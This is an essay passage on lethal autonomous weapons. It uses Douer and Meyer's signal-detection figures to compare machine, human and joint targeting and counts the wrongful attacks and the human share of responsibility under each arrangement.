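Douer and Meyer think future weapons will almost certainly be better than people at telling combatants from non-combatants and at estimating the risk to civilians. A machine does not fire out of fear or revenge, and it can wait for better evidence when a soldier might shoot in self-defence. Russia made the related claim at the September meeting that these weapons can significantly reduce the harmful effects of attacks.

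The arithmetic supports the argument if the improvement is real. With Douer and Meyer's payoffs, a module with a d' of 3 working alone would attack 176 targets and 27 non-targets in every 1,000 objects. An operator and a module with a d' of 2 each would together attack 162 targets and 35 non-targets. Insisting on the second system because it gives the human a larger share of responsibility would mean more wrongful attacks and more missed targets.

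Such figures are only as reliable as the tests that produced them. Enemies disguise themselves and change their behaviour, and civilians in a new city may not look like those in the training data. A person who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target but may look almost the same as a moment earlier. Greater accuracy can also encourage the military to use a system more. If the better module made attacks so easy that the military applied it to over 30 per cent more objects, it would attack more non-targets in total than the weaker system.

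A classifier can also add restraint without removing the human. Suppose the military keeps the operator and module with a d' of 2 each, but no longer lets the operator order an attack on an object that the module classifies as a non-target, so the weapon fires only if both identify a target. For every 1,000 objects, the weapon then attacks 20 non-targets instead of 35, and the human share falls from 55 per cent to 23. It also attacks 132 targets instead of 162, which a commander might accept when planning a strike on a city but not when missiles are approaching a ship.
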